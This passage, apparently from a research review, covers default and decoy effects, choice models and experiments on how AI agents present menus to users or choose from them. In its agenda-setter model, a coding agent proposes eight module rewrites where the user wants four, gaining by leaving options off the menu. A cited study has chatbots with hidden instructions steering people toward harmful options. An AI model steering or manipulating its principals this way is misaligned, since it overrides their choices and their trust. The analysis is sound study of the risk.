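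Some people also avoid the information they would need to judge a default. Momsen and Schneider (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning, Information Avoidance, and Default Bias*, asked about 2,300 people to choose between two charity donation options worth $100. The default effect was considerably larger when participants could avoid information about the options. Participants also gave less weight to new information when there was a default, even one they had picked themselves. A link to the full price list may not help a user much if they have already seen a plan marked as the default.

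### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in questions, with 73,675 participants. The average default effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Among the 38 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, defaults moved choices by an average of 27 percentage points.

The average effect doesn't reliably predict what a particular default will do. Defaults had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, no significant effect in ten, and a significant effect in the opposite direction in two. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in results, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between the studies. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and the effect of a new default could easily fall outside it.

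Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. They were also larger when raters judged that a study's default would look like a recommendation or the status quo. The raters' scores for ease were unrelated to the size of the effect. This seems to conflict with the Afghan results, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch, and the raters had to guess participants' reasons from descriptions of the studies. Together, these factors left most of the variation in effects unexplained.

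Average effects in the literature can be too large because studies with clear positive results are easier to publish. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this publication bias and found no sign that it had inflated their estimate. One method suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. But such methods work poorly when results vary this much, so these findings are only weak evidence against inflation. *The Limits of Defaults* notes that recent experiments have found smaller and less consistent effects than the early ones.

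In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 publications on nudges (changes to how options are presented that leave people free to choose) and estimated an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The same year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a correction for publication bias and found an average close to zero. Both averages cover reminders, labels and many other techniques as well as defaults, so neither is an estimate of the default effect alone.

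The correction is a good reason to distrust averages of many small published experiments, including those on defaults. It is a much weaker reason to doubt individual results as clear as the one from Afghanistan, where the estimated effect in a randomised experiment with 949 people was 40 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. Selective publication may make defaults look more dependable than they are, but it cannot make a negligible effect look that large in an experiment of that size.

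## Models of why menus matter and of what a menu-setter can gain

An experiment shows how one menu shifted people's choices, but to predict the effect of an untested menu, we need a model of how people choose. The simplest models rule out the attraction effect. Others allow it but explain it by different causes, and so predict that it disappears under different conditions. Models of the menu-setter show that a setter can gain far more by leaving an option out than by adding a decoy, even when the chooser makes no mistakes.

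### The logit rule and a context bonus

The logit rule gives every option a value *v* and makes its share of choices proportional to the exponential of that value:

share of *i* = exp(v_i) ÷ (sum of exp(v_j) over every option *j* on the menu)

Suppose Fast and Cheap both have a value of 0. Since exp(0) is 1, each gets 50% of choices. If Legacy is added with a value of −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so Fast and Cheap each fall to 1 ÷ 2.135, or 46.8%, and Legacy gets 6.3%.

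Under this rule, the ratio between two options' shares depends only on the values of those two options, so the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and therefore regularity. Models that give each customer a fixed ranking allow the ratio to change, but *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026) notes that they, like most standard models, also satisfy regularity. No model that satisfies regularity can explain a decoy that raises the target's absolute share.

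A model can explain that only if the value of Fast depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose the presence of Legacy adds a context bonus of 0.4 to Fast's value. Fast's share is then exp(0.4), or about 1.492, divided by 2.627, which is 56.8%.

| Menu | Fast | Cheap | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Cheap | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |
| Legacy added, no bonus | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| Legacy added, bonus of 0.1 | 49.3% | 44.6% | 6.0% |
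| Legacy added, bonus of 0.4 | 56.8% | 38.1% | 5.2% |

The bonus has to exceed about 0.13 to raise Fast's absolute share and so violate regularity. A smaller bonus raises only Fast's relative share, because Legacy takes more customers from Fast than the bonus adds. This may partly explain why pooled experiments find robust changes in relative shares but only weak ones in absolute shares. Producing the average 9-point gain in the 1982 decoy experiment from an even split would take a bonus of about 0.5.

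*DeepHalo* (2026) gives the general form, in which an option's value is its own worth plus the effects of each other option present, each pair of others, and so on up to the whole menu. With all these terms included, the formula can fit any set of choice shares, so it describes menu effects without explaining them. An explanation also requires specifying which options gain value from the menu and when.

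### Comparisons within the menu

Simonson and Tversky proposed two sources. The first is tradeoff contrast, in which people judge an exchange rate by the other exchange rates they have seen. Going from Cheap to Fast costs $10 for each extra 1,000 reads a second, while going from Cheap to Legacy costs $15, so the extra speed of Fast looks like a good deal by comparison.

In one of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, people first chose among computers in which extra memory cost either $4 or $0.50 per kilobyte. They then chose between computers in which it cost $2 per kilobyte. Of the people who had seen the high price, 52% chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen the low price. This is sensible if people can infer from the earlier prices what memory usually costs. But Simonson and Tversky found a similar shift with gifts made up of cash and coupons for books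 or music, where people couldn't learn from the earlier offers what a coupon was worth to them.

Their second source extends loss aversion from the status quo to the other options on the menu. People compare each option with every other one and give its disadvantages more weight than its advantages. Suppose a user values 1,000 reads a second at $10 a month and counts every disadvantage double. Compared with Cheap, Fast has speed worth $50 more but costs $50 more, so it scores 50 − 100 = −50. Cheap scores the same against Fast. Adding up each plan's comparisons gives these totals:

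| Menu | Fast | Cheap | Third plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Cheap | −50 | −50 | – |
| Fast, Cheap, Premium | −100 | −150 | −150 |
| Fast, Cheap, Legacy | −30 | −70 | −120 |

Premium offers speed at the same $10 rate, so there is no tradeoff contrast, but Fast still comes out ahead because it is never far behind on any attribute. In this simple version, loss aversion also produces the attraction effect. If only losses of speed count double, adding Fast between Cheap and Premium widens Premium's lead over Cheap from 100 to 150. This resembles the polarization that Simonson and Tversky found in choices between price and quality. Their later model, in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, adds a component for the background of past options to one for comparisons within the menu.

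Another family of models does not assume loss aversion. In these models, a chooser repeatedly compares two options on one attribute, and each comparison adds evidence for the winner until one option has enough to be chosen. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) cites eye-tracking studies in which people typically looked at options this way. With only Fast and Cheap on the menu, each wins one comparison. With Legacy added, Fast wins three, Cheap two and Legacy one, so counting wins is enough to produce an attraction effect.

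It doesn't give a compromise effect, because with Premium instead of Legacy, each of the three plans wins two comparisons. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) prove a related result for their additive rule, which scores an option by its rank on each attribute, weighted by the attention that attribute gets. The rule allows the attraction effect but not the compromise effect, because an option ranked second on everything cannot outscore both extremes.

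A model therefore needs to count how much an option wins by. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* does this with the following formula:

V(x) = sum, over every other option *y* and every attribute *n*, of x_n ÷ (x_n + y_n)

Pairwise normalization compares a plan with each rival on one attribute at a time, divides the plan's score by the sum of the two scores, and adds up the results. Suppose Fast scores 8 for speed and 4 for low price, while Cheap scores 4 and 8. Each plan's total is 1. If we add a Premium plan that scores 10 and 2, the totals become 2.11 for Fast, 2.09 for Cheap and 1.80 for Premium, so Fast, now the middle plan, moves slightly ahead.

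If people build up evidence this way, the attraction effect should be stronger when the layout makes attributes easier to compare. The registered report on apartments found no such difference, which counts against this account, though layout may matter little when there are only a few numbers to read.

### Inference from what is on offer

People can also learn from a menu. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, describes a fully rational consumer who uses the products on the market to work out what would suit them. As *Extending Compromise Effect Models* summarises the idea, people are unsure how much of an attribute they want but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's.

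A user may know that an application's traffic is about average for the provider's customers, but not how many reads a second it needs. This user learns little from a menu of 4,000 and 9,000, but can sensibly guess 9,000 from a menu of 4,000, 9,000 and 14,000, and so picks the middle option without any bias. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) similarly shows that some formulas devised to describe the compromise effect follow from rational choice by people who are uncertain of their preferences.

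The inference is only as reliable as the process that produced the menu. A provider's price list at least roughly reflects what its customers buy, but three plans that a coding agent picked from that list may not, and the middle one may suit nobody in particular. Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) shows that a seller can also exploit the inference. A firm may introduce what the paper calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality, because it makes customers want a better version of another product.

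If people already know the whole range of options on the market, they learn nothing new from a shortlist drawn from it, so inference models predict no effect. Comparison models predict that the effect will remain, because people still see the options side by side.

Simonson and Tversky tested this with microwave ovens as well as the cameras described earlier. Everyone first studied five ovens from a shop catalogue. Then 60 people chose between an Emerson and a Panasonic, each at 35% off, and 43% chose the Panasonic. Another 60 could also choose a larger Panasonic at only 10% off, and 60% chose the smaller Panasonic. This favours comparison as the explanation, but the result was significant only on a one-sided test, and some people may have assumed that the experimenters had a reason for their shortlist. Telling people that a lottery had picked the options would be a cleaner test.

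Each account may be right about different people. An experienced buyer has little to learn from a menu, but someone who has never bought storage may learn most of what they know about it from the menu.

### Attention, and models that allow repulsion

A model that always gives the target a bonus cannot easily explain experiments in which decoys helped the competitor. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) uses attention to explain why decoys can help either the target or the competitor. In its model, a person notices each option with some fixed probability, and noticing one option may bring another to mind. The person then picks the best of the options considered, or nothing if none came to mind.

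Suppose a user would prefer Fast to Cheap and Cheap to Legacy, but has only a 50% chance of noticing each one. The result depends on which plan Legacy brings to mind:

| | Fast | Cheap | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy not on the menu | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Legacy brings Fast to mind | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Legacy brings Cheap to mind | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The second row shows an attraction effect that breaks regularity. In the third row, Legacy helps Fast's competitor, and Fast's relative share falls from 67% to 57%. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen when a poor option makes similar ones look bad and turns attention to something different. They obtain a compromise effect by assuming that the extreme options bring the middle one to mind, but not the reverse.

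This flexibility is also a weakness, because the model doesn't predict which plan Legacy will bring to mind. It does make some firm predictions. If one option can bring a second to mind, and the second can then bring up a third, the boost an added option gives to another never grows as the menu gets longer. That fits the simulated grocery shop, where both effects shrank between three options and nine. The model also predicts that a user who notices every plan, as seems likely with three lines of text, will take the best one, so the decoy will have no effect. Attention therefore better explains decoy effects on a website with thousands of diamonds than in a short question from a coding agent.

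Options that people can see but not choose provide another test. A sold-out plan called Turbo, with 10,000 reads a second for $70, would beat Fast on both speed and price. A person who learns about quality from every visible option should think less of Fast after seeing Turbo. If all six rankings of the three options are equally likely, learning that Turbo beats Fast raises the chance that Cheap also beats Fast from one half to two thirds. On the attention account, Turbo should instead bring Fast to mind and increase Fast's share.

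Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which the similar, worse option gained share. But in Simonson and Tversky's own tests, its share sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. They suspected that the result depends on why people think the other option is unavailable, since a sold-out product may be popular and a discontinued one unpopular.

### When a default is better than an active choice

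None of these models covers defaults, which leave the options unchanged. Carroll and colleagues built theirs for retirement plans. Each worker has an ideal contribution rate *s* and starts at a default rate *d*. In every period, the worker draws a random cost of switching, *c*, which is low on a quiet day and high on a busy one. The worker can pay *c* and move to the ideal rate for good, or keep the default for another period and suffer a loss *L* that grows with the square of the distance:

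L = κ(s − d)²

Here κ sets how much a given distance matters. It can make sense to wait for a quiet day. But a worker who procrastinates, with the β below 1 that appeared in the Afghan savings study, waits too long. If *p* is the chance that a day's cost is low enough for the worker to act, the expected total loss φ is:

φ = (average cost on the days the worker would act) + L × (1 − p) ÷ p

An active choice makes everyone incur the cost immediately. The next table shows the results for costs spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.75 and a κ of 100, values that Carroll and colleagues use in an illustration. A β of 0.5 represents strong procrastination.

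| Distance between default and ideal rate | Default, no procrastination (β = 1) | Default, strong procrastination (β = 0.5) | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of pay | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 7% of pay | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 16% of pay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Workers who don't procrastinate never gain from being forced to choose. Procrastinators do gain if the default is moderately wrong for them, because it harms them but they still put off switching. A worse default can even help them by making them switch immediately, as it does for the procrastinator in the last row, who ends up better off than the one in the middle row.

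So the best policy depends on how much workers procrastinate and how much their ideal rates differ:

- If procrastination is mild and workers want similar rates, a default in the middle of those rates is best.
- If procrastination is mild but workers want very different rates, the best default lies towards one end. Workers near it can wait for a quiet day, while those far from it switch at once.
- If procrastination is severe, an active choice is best. At intermediate levels, an active choice is best only if workers' ideal rates differ enough.

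This contradicts the appealing rule that a good default is the one the fewest people reject. In earlier work with the same kind of model, Choi, Laibson and colleagues calculated optimal defaults for four companies. Their results suggest the best default contribution rate is likely to be zero, the rate that earns the full employer match, or the highest rate allowed.

Some of the payroll evidence supports the model. Workers who eventually chose higher rates, and so lost more by staying at the opt-in default of zero, joined sooner. Workers who had to choose straight away picked rates similar to the ones opt-in workers reached after 30 months, so the deadline does not seem to have made them choose carelessly.

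The model assumes that workers know their ideal savings rate better than the employer does and don't take the default as advice. These assumptions are plausible for a savings rate but not for a choice of investment fund, where Carroll and colleagues think a well-chosen default is probably better. They suggest requiring workers to state a savings rate but putting the money in a default fund unless they pick another.

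Procrastination matters less when a coding agent stops work until the user answers. In that case, a default can help but not hurt a user who correctly weighs the effort of comparing plans against the loss from a poor one, as long as rejecting the default takes no more effort than answering an open question. The argument for requiring an active choice therefore depends on users who press enter without thinking or trust the default plan more than they should.

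### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Carroll and colleagues assume a benevolent employer. In Romer and Rosenthal's model of public spending, the menu-setter's preferences differ from the voters'. The model's logic is simplest with one principal.

Suppose a user wants a coding agent to rewrite four modules of a large program, but the agent's training has left it favouring ten. If the user declines the agent's proposal, nothing changes, so the fallback is zero. The user's loss is the difference between the number of modules rewritten and four, so rewriting eight is as bad for the user as rewriting none. If the agent offers a single proposal, the user will accept anything up to eight (assuming, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that people accept when they are indifferent). The agent therefore proposes eight, twice as many as the user wanted.

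The user correctly judges eight modules to be as good as none. The agent's gain comes entirely from leaving the option of four modules off the menu, so a perfectly rational user is just as exposed as anyone else.

More generally, if the principal wants *w* and the fallback *f* is smaller, the largest acceptable offer is:

2w − f

Raising the fallback from 0 to 2 lowers the offer from eight modules to six. With a fallback of 4, the agent can gain nothing. The agent's own preference also limits the offer, since an agent that wanted only six modules would propose six even with a fallback of 0.

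A worse fallback therefore strengthens the setter's position. Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one even though all of them would have preferred a cheaper new one. Romer and Rosenthal warned that making public agencies justify their budgets from zero could increase spending for the same reason.

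The model was later tested in Oregon, where school districts had to ask voters to approve their budgets. Before 1987, a rejection often left a district with little or nothing to spend. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose proposal failed could still spend at least what it had spent the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this rule sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for large budgets. The effect is in the direction the model predicts, though the evidence comes from one policy change in one state.

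The setter has power only if nobody else can propose an alternative, a condition Romer and Rosenthal call barriers to entry. If the user can effortlessly type "rewrite four", the agent's advantage disappears. If working out and typing a counterproposal takes effort that the user minds as much as one extra module, the user will accept five modules but not six. The agent therefore gains as many extra modules as the user's effort is worth, up to the original four.

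Repeated offers don't help a setter who faces one principal, because the principal can turn down any proposal that would make things worse. A group is more vulnerable to them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals to a legislature, adapting each to the result of the last vote. Under conditions that hold in many policy settings, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default. This could matter for an AI system that puts a series of proposals to a board or a committee.

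### Decoys and omissions compared

We can use the logit rule to compare adding a decoy with omitting an option. Let Fast and Cheap again have a value of 0, and let users also decline both, which has a value of −2. Fast then gets 46.8% of choices. An agent that favours Fast can raise that share to 54.0% by adding Legacy, with the full bonus of 0.4, or to 88.1% by leaving Cheap off the menu. The 88.1% is probably too high, because the logit rule doesn't account for the possibility that people who wanted Cheap are especially reluctant to pay for Fast. But omitting Cheap would still gain more than adding Legacy if only a fifth of those people switched to Fast and the rest declined.

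*Optimal Product Line Design When Consumers Exhibit Choice Set-Dependent Preferences* models a firm that chooses its products both to charge keen customers more and to change how each product looks beside the others.

An AI system may also omit an option by mistake, without favouring any other. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI that may misread a menu and then recommends the highest-ranked option in its version of the menu. They assume only that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the AI's version.

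On that assumption, an observer can sometimes tell misreading from preference. Suppose the AI recommends Balanced when that is the only plan, but Fast when Balanced, Fast and Cheap are all available. It must have known about Balanced the second time and ranked Fast higher. But if it never recommends Balanced, even when that is the only plan, its recommendations don't reveal where it ranks Balanced. Kops and Tsakas show that an AI's recommendations can all match a person's preferences while its underlying ranking does not. Correcting the misreading could then make its recommendations worse for that person, because the AI might start recommending a plan that it had always overlooked and that it ranks too high.

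## Experiments in which an AI system arranges the choice or makes it

Software can help people choose better by selecting what they see first, and a chatbot can shift people's answers by describing one option as the current arrangement. No AI system in these experiments wrote a decoy and presented it to a person, so the experiments don't show how well such decoys would work. The language models tested so far were poor at predicting what a particular person would choose. AI agents that choose for someone else are often influenced more than people are by preselected options, suggestions and the order of a list.

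### Computing what a chooser sees first

In 2023, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths used a game to measure how much a menu-setter can help a chooser with limited attention. Cherep, Maes and Singh later gave the game to language models, and describe it in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025). A player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The player sees how many points each kind of prize is worth, but not how many of each kind a basket holds, and gives up 2 points to uncover each number.

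In half of the default experiment's games, a default was on offer, namely the basket with the most prizes in total. Here is an invented example:

| | Prize A (20 points each) | Prize B (10 points each) | Number of prizes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 140 points |
| Basket 2 (default) | 4 | 5 | 9 | 130 points |

The default is the wrong basket in this example but would be the right one if both prizes were worth 15 points. The rule is based on what the menu-setter knows about the baskets, not on what the prizes are worth to the player. A coding agent is in a similar position if it has tested both storage plans but doesn't know how much the user would pay for speed.

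People picked this basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% of the time when it was. The default raised their average earnings from 161 points to 175, which is from about a third to about three quarters of the way between choosing at random (150 points) and the best possible play (about 184).

A fixed rule set the default, but Callaway and colleagues computed which numbers to uncover at the start. They used a resource-rational model, which assumes that people choose as well as they can given the effort of gathering and processing information. Such a model predicts how well the player will do from any starting display, so a program can search for the display with the highest expected score.

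Each player saw six numbers for free, in games with five baskets and five prizes:

| Numbers uncovered at the start | People's average earnings |
|---|---|
| Six at random | 163 points |
| Three at random, three of the most extreme | 170 points |
| Three at random, three chosen with the model | 174 points |

The computed display worked best, but the simple rule of showing extreme numbers achieved about 60% of the gain. The experimenters knew exactly what each basket was worth to the player, whereas an agent usually has to guess what its principal values. A menu-setter with other interests could use the same method to search for the display most likely to make people pick a particular basket.

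### When a chatbot puts the question

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, studied 1,100 people who answered a hypothetical question from a chatbot. One question was how to divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways, and another was which of two teaching jobs to take. Some people read that one of the options was the current arrangement, while others read a neutral version. These are the shares choosing one of the two options in each problem, pooled across the study's two kinds of preceding conversation:

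| Option | The other option was current | Neither was current | This option was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 60% on cars, 40% on highways | 15% | 22% | 49% |
| College A | 55% | 56% | 71% |

The jobs result is weak evidence of bias, because leaving a job has real drawbacks and staying may be sensible. The budget result is harder to explain that way, though people may have assumed that someone chose the current split for a reason. The result for a third problem, about investments, is hard to interpret because the published choice shares conflict with the reported finding of no effect.

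Before asking about the budget, the chatbot gave some people simple yes-or-no questions and others a tiring series of comparisons and a memory task. The effect on the budget choice was 37 percentage points after the simple conversation and 32 after the tiring one, so mental fatigue did not make people noticeably more likely to keep the current split.

This was not quite a default, since everyone had to type a reply. The study shows that people respond to a stated status quo in a chat window much as they do on paper. It does not show that an AI system can work out which status quo to present, because the researchers wrote the scenarios and the language model only delivered them.

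A chatbot can also change which options people prefer without changing the menu. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated four options in hypothetical situations, talked to an AI agent and then rated the same options again. One option was good and three were harmful. Some agents had hidden instructions to promote a harmful option.

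In emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to a manipulative agent and 13% after talking to a neutral one. In financial decisions, the rate was about 61% with the manipulative agent and either 28% or 36% with the neutral one, as the paper reports both numbers. The list of options stayed the same, so the conversation alone caused the difference. If an AI system both wrote a menu and discussed it with the user, a shift in choices would not show whether the menu or the conversation had caused it.

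### Predicting what a particular person will choose

To steer someone deliberately with a menu, a menu-setter has to predict how changing the menu would change that person's choice. An agent can correctly predict that a user will pick Cheap from the current menu and still not know whether making Fast the default would change that choice.

Pilli and Nallur tested whether language models could predict the 1,100 people's answers. Each model received a person's age, sex, country and other details, along with the conversation up to the decision. GPT-4.1 had the highest precision, at 0.685. GPT-5 scored between 0.53 and 0.62, depending on how strongly it was instructed to behave like a human.

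A second paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), added 548 people who faced three framing problems. In one, they chose whether to drive or take public transport for a ten-mile trip, with or without a reminder about the environment. The paper's other 1,100 participants are the same people as in the first paper, so the two studies are not independent.

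GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged from 48% to 76% across the six problems. On some of them, always guessing the same answer would have been more accurate. GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time about the road-safety budget, but always guessing an equal split would have been right 73% of the time. For the teaching jobs it was right 53% of the time, and always guessing College A would have been right about 60% of the time.

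The models also made little use of what people had said. When the researchers replaced each person's side of the conversation with random text, accuracy hardly changed. The conversations were short and about unrelated subjects such as music, so they may have contained few useful clues. A coding agent that has worked with someone for months has much more information about that person, and newer models may use it better.

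Pilli and Nallur also report that GPT-4.1 reproduced the biases of the group as a whole, but their effect sizes for the status quo problems do not show this. The human effect size for the jobs problem matches a comparison between the 70% of people with jobs at College A who chose to stay and the 47% at College B who did. That difference mostly reflects which college people preferred. A model that always picked College A would produce a very large effect size without any bias towards the status quo, and GPT-4.1's effect size on this problem was close to the maximum.

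These results give little reason to think that the models tested could tailor a menu to one principal's weaknesses. But a menu-setter doesn't need to know much about individuals to exploit an effect that works on most people. Someone who wanted more money spent on cars could describe the 60–40 split to everybody as the current one.

### Agents that keep the preselected option

People increasingly let AI agents choose from menus for them. Cherep and colleagues gave the basket game to eight language models. When no basket was marked as the default, most of the models picked the basket in question about as often as people did. When that basket was marked as the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini picked it every time, compared with 88% of the time for people.

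Accepting this default was a good strategy, though. GPT-4o earned about 163 points without a default and 180 with one, slightly more than people earned. The numbers in the baskets were hidden, so a model could not identify a poor default in advance.

The models' responses to suggestions are better evidence of a fault. In some games, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number. People picked the suggested basket 37% of the time, while the models picked it between 62% and 99% of the time. GPT-4o earned 171 points without a suggestion and no more than 159 with one, even though the games with suggestions offered an extra basket. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of how people had played, did not solve the problem.

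More recent agents also follow defaults. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as they shopped for a meal on a simulated grocery website. The agents chose between two products in each of six categories. Half ran with reasoning off and half with it set to high.

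| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No product marked | 50% | 49% |
| One product preselected | 92% | 86% |
| One product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The figures are estimated shares choosing the target product, which was picked arbitrarily when nothing was preselected. Without reasoning, preselecting the target raised its estimated share by 42 percentage points compared with no preselection, and by 84 points compared with preselecting the rival product.

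Reasoning slightly reduced the default effect, mainly in the larger models, but made agents slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction label. Following the label may be sensible, since the label gives information about the products. A preselection alone gives much less information, but agents with high reasoning still kept the preselected option 86% of the time.

The shopper had expressed no preference between the products, so the agent had little reason to reject the one already selected. The experiment shows that the website's designer may make the choice when the principal's instructions don't cover it, but not that an agent would keep a default its principal had asked it to avoid. An agent that compiles a shortlist for its user could pass on the designer's influence, for example by recommending Fast because the provider's page had already selected it.

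### Added options that change a model's choice

Halimeh and colleagues cite an experiment by Bösch (2025) in which decoys systematically influenced which products were chosen by AI agents that use websites. More controlled tests have examined independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they do not establish an attraction effect.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. When one portfolio had a higher expected return and lower risk, every model reliably preferred it. But adding a dominated third portfolio changed the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means the odds stayed the same, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50.

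The index measures how much the odds moved, but not whether they moved towards the portfolio that dominated the added one. A model that strongly prefers one portfolio will usually still pick it even when the odds change, so the effect matters mostly when two options are close. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, and might do better if they could reason first.

Training can make a model more or less sensitive to added options. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, as a principal might want. Its score on the index fell from 0.92 to 0.59 or 0.36, depending on the attitude. With a method that also penalised changes caused by dominated options, the scores were 0.80 and 0.95. Teaching a model what its principal wants can therefore also make it easier to influence through the menu, unless the training counteracts this.

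An added option can also take share from whatever it resembles. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial service that reads a text and gives a probability for each label on a list. In one test, they started with the right label and its strongest wrong rival, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. The average probabilities for 547 difficult texts were:

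| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Three labels | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Neither original label gained absolute share, so these averages satisfy regularity. But they also show a similarity effect, because the paraphrase took far more share from the wrong label than from the right one, raising the right label's relative share from 66% to 73%. Adding a label that merely resembled the wrong one had a weaker effect in the same direction. It raised the odds in favour of the right label by about 10%, whereas an attraction effect would have lowered them.

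The finding matters to a principal even though these labels were not decoys. If an agent shows a user that it is 70% confident in Fast, that number may depend on which other plans the agent considered. Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated this dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but the service then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

### Position, and what the principal has asked for

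Order matters most to many agents when the options are otherwise hard to tell apart. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents running on 17 models choose between pairs of products on a shopping website. They first used ordinary pairs, then pairs with the same customer rating, and finally gave those pairs the same price as well. The table shows how much viewing a product first changed its chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

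| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −11 | −47 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −27 | −40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | −38 | −24 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −2 | −5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +92 | +93 |
| People | +4 | – | – |

With ratings and prices equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the product it saw first only about 26% of the time. GPT-5 showed little sign of this pattern, and GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always took the first product. The human figure comes from only 30 people, who never saw the matched pairs, so we can't tell whether order would have affected their choices more in those pairs too.

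Products with the same rating and price can still differ in ways that matter to the user, and an agent that chooses between them by position ignores those differences. If two products are equally good, though, it makes no difference to the user which one the agent buys. Buchanan and Foster make this point about their own models, many of which strongly favoured one position even when both portfolios were identical.

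On ordinary pairs of products, adding a message such as "This product is a best seller!" raised a product's chance of being chosen by 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 points for people. In follow-up tests with six models, Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, and the average effect of such messages almost disappeared.

However, the agents gave too much weight to stated preferences. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, they followed the messages almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. A user who tells an agent that speed matters might therefore get the fastest storage plan, even if a slightly slower one costs half as much.

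## Product records from AI agents that put questions to their users

Coding agents already write menus for their users during ordinary work, but the companies that make them have published almost nothing about which options people pick. The public records cover how the agents ask questions, what happened in July 2026 when one agent stopped waiting for answers, and how often users approve what an agent proposes. None of these records measures a default effect, because no company has reported an experiment that varied the preselected answer.

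### The format of the questions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, each have a tool that lets the model ask the user multiple-choice questions during a task. The model writes both the questions and the options. Rao (2026), in *Feat: request user input tool*, set out the format for Codex in January 2026. Anthropic's developer guide gives the limits for Claude.

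| | Claude | Codex (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at a time | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3, preferably 1 |
| Options per question | 2 to 4 | 2 or 3, or none if the question is open |
| Can the user pick several options? | If Claude allows it | No |
| Text for each option | A label and a description | A label of 1 to 5 words and one short sentence |

The low limits force the model to leave out options. If a provider sells six storage plans, a single question from Claude can list at most four, and one from Codex at most three. Since an omission affects even users with settled preferences, which plans the model lists probably matters more than how it orders or labels them.

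According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code users can type an answer in an "Other" row or a notes field rather than choose from the list. Claude Code passes the text to Claude in neutral wording so that Claude follows it, even if the user asks it to wait or explain first. So before choosing a plan, a user can ask which ones Claude left out.

Under Rao's instructions, the Codex model decides whether to offer a free-text choice. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* also describes ways to interrupt the agent or send it new input mid-task, so users are never strictly limited to the list. But doing either takes more effort than filling in a text box, so some users will probably settle for a listed option.

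Decoys are less likely to influence choices in this format than in a price table. A question with two options has no room for a decoy or a middle option. Questions with three or four options do, but the model describes the options mostly in words, and Yang and Lynn found that meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the attraction effect. Descriptions that list speeds and prices, as they might for storage plans, would not have this benefit.

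### Recommended, first and preselected

Rao's instructions tell the Codex model to put its recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to the label. The label gives advice and the position sets the order, but neither makes the option a default.

A single option can easily be recommended, listed first and preselected. Many terminal menus start with the cursor on the first option, so pressing enter accepts it. If Codex shows its questions this way, all three apply to the same option. Suppose that 80% of users then chose Fast. A researcher could not tell from that count how many trusted the recommendation, how many stopped reading after the first line, how many pressed enter without thinking, and how many would have picked Fast from any list.

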